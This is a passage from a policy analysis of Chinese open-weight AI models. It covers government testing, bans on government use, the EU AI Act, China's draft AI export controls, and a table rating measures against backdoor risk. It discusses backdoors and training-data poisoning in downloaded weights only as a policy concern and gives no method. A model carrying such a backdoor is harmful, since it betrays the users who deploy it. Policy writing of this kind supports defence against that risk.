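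Governments have done more testing. By the summer of 2026, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models in about a year and a half, and it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute within days. But its work has been irregular. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of release but that the results went unpublished for months.

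Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use in early 2025, mainly over concern about data reaching China, which is a different problem from a backdoor in downloaded weights. The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of openly licensed models from some paperwork unless a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", but they must still publish a summary of their training data. Such a summary is far too general to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

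China may do more to limit Chinese open weights than the United States has. On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work, but would exempt technology that is already public. Citing an account linked to state television, Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that restrictions would apply to models that used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, have more than 2 trillion weights, or rank among the world's ten most capable.

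Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion weights. Since Kimi K3 is already public, the limits would matter for its successors. The limits would not be a ban, and within a week of the announcement the same state-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained permission to publish models and license them abroad. The ministries took comments until 15 November and appear not to have issued a final version since.

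Beijing's draft AI export rules could make foreign users less safe from tampering. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft doesn't cover access through online interfaces. A Chinese company that couldn't publish its best model could still sell foreigners access to it, and those customers would have no weights to scan or freeze. The limits would barely affect propagandists, because the models known to suit their work are hundreds of times smaller than the ones the draft would restrict.

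The table below compares the measures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the risk of backdoors | Effect on propagandists who host models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General limits on publishing weights | Not adopted in the United States | Fewer new models to worry about, but some users may move to less trusted ones | Small at first; larger over time if all countries took part |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal work and critical infrastructure | Proposed by the House chairmen | Lower where the ban applies; no help against altered copies of other models | None |
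| American open-weight programme | Proposed in several forms | Lower if users switch from developers they trust less | None, or slightly better tools |
| Government testing | Under way for some models, with no general requirement | Somewhat lower; works better for built-in slant | Almost none |
| AI bill of materials | Proposed by the House chairmen | Doesn't prevent a backdoor, but speeds up the response to one | None |
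| Public notice that a company uses a Chinese model | Under discussion in the administration | Little without test results | None |
| Chinese export limits | Draft | Mixed: fewer new Chinese weights, but more reliance on services that outsiders can't inspect | Almost none |
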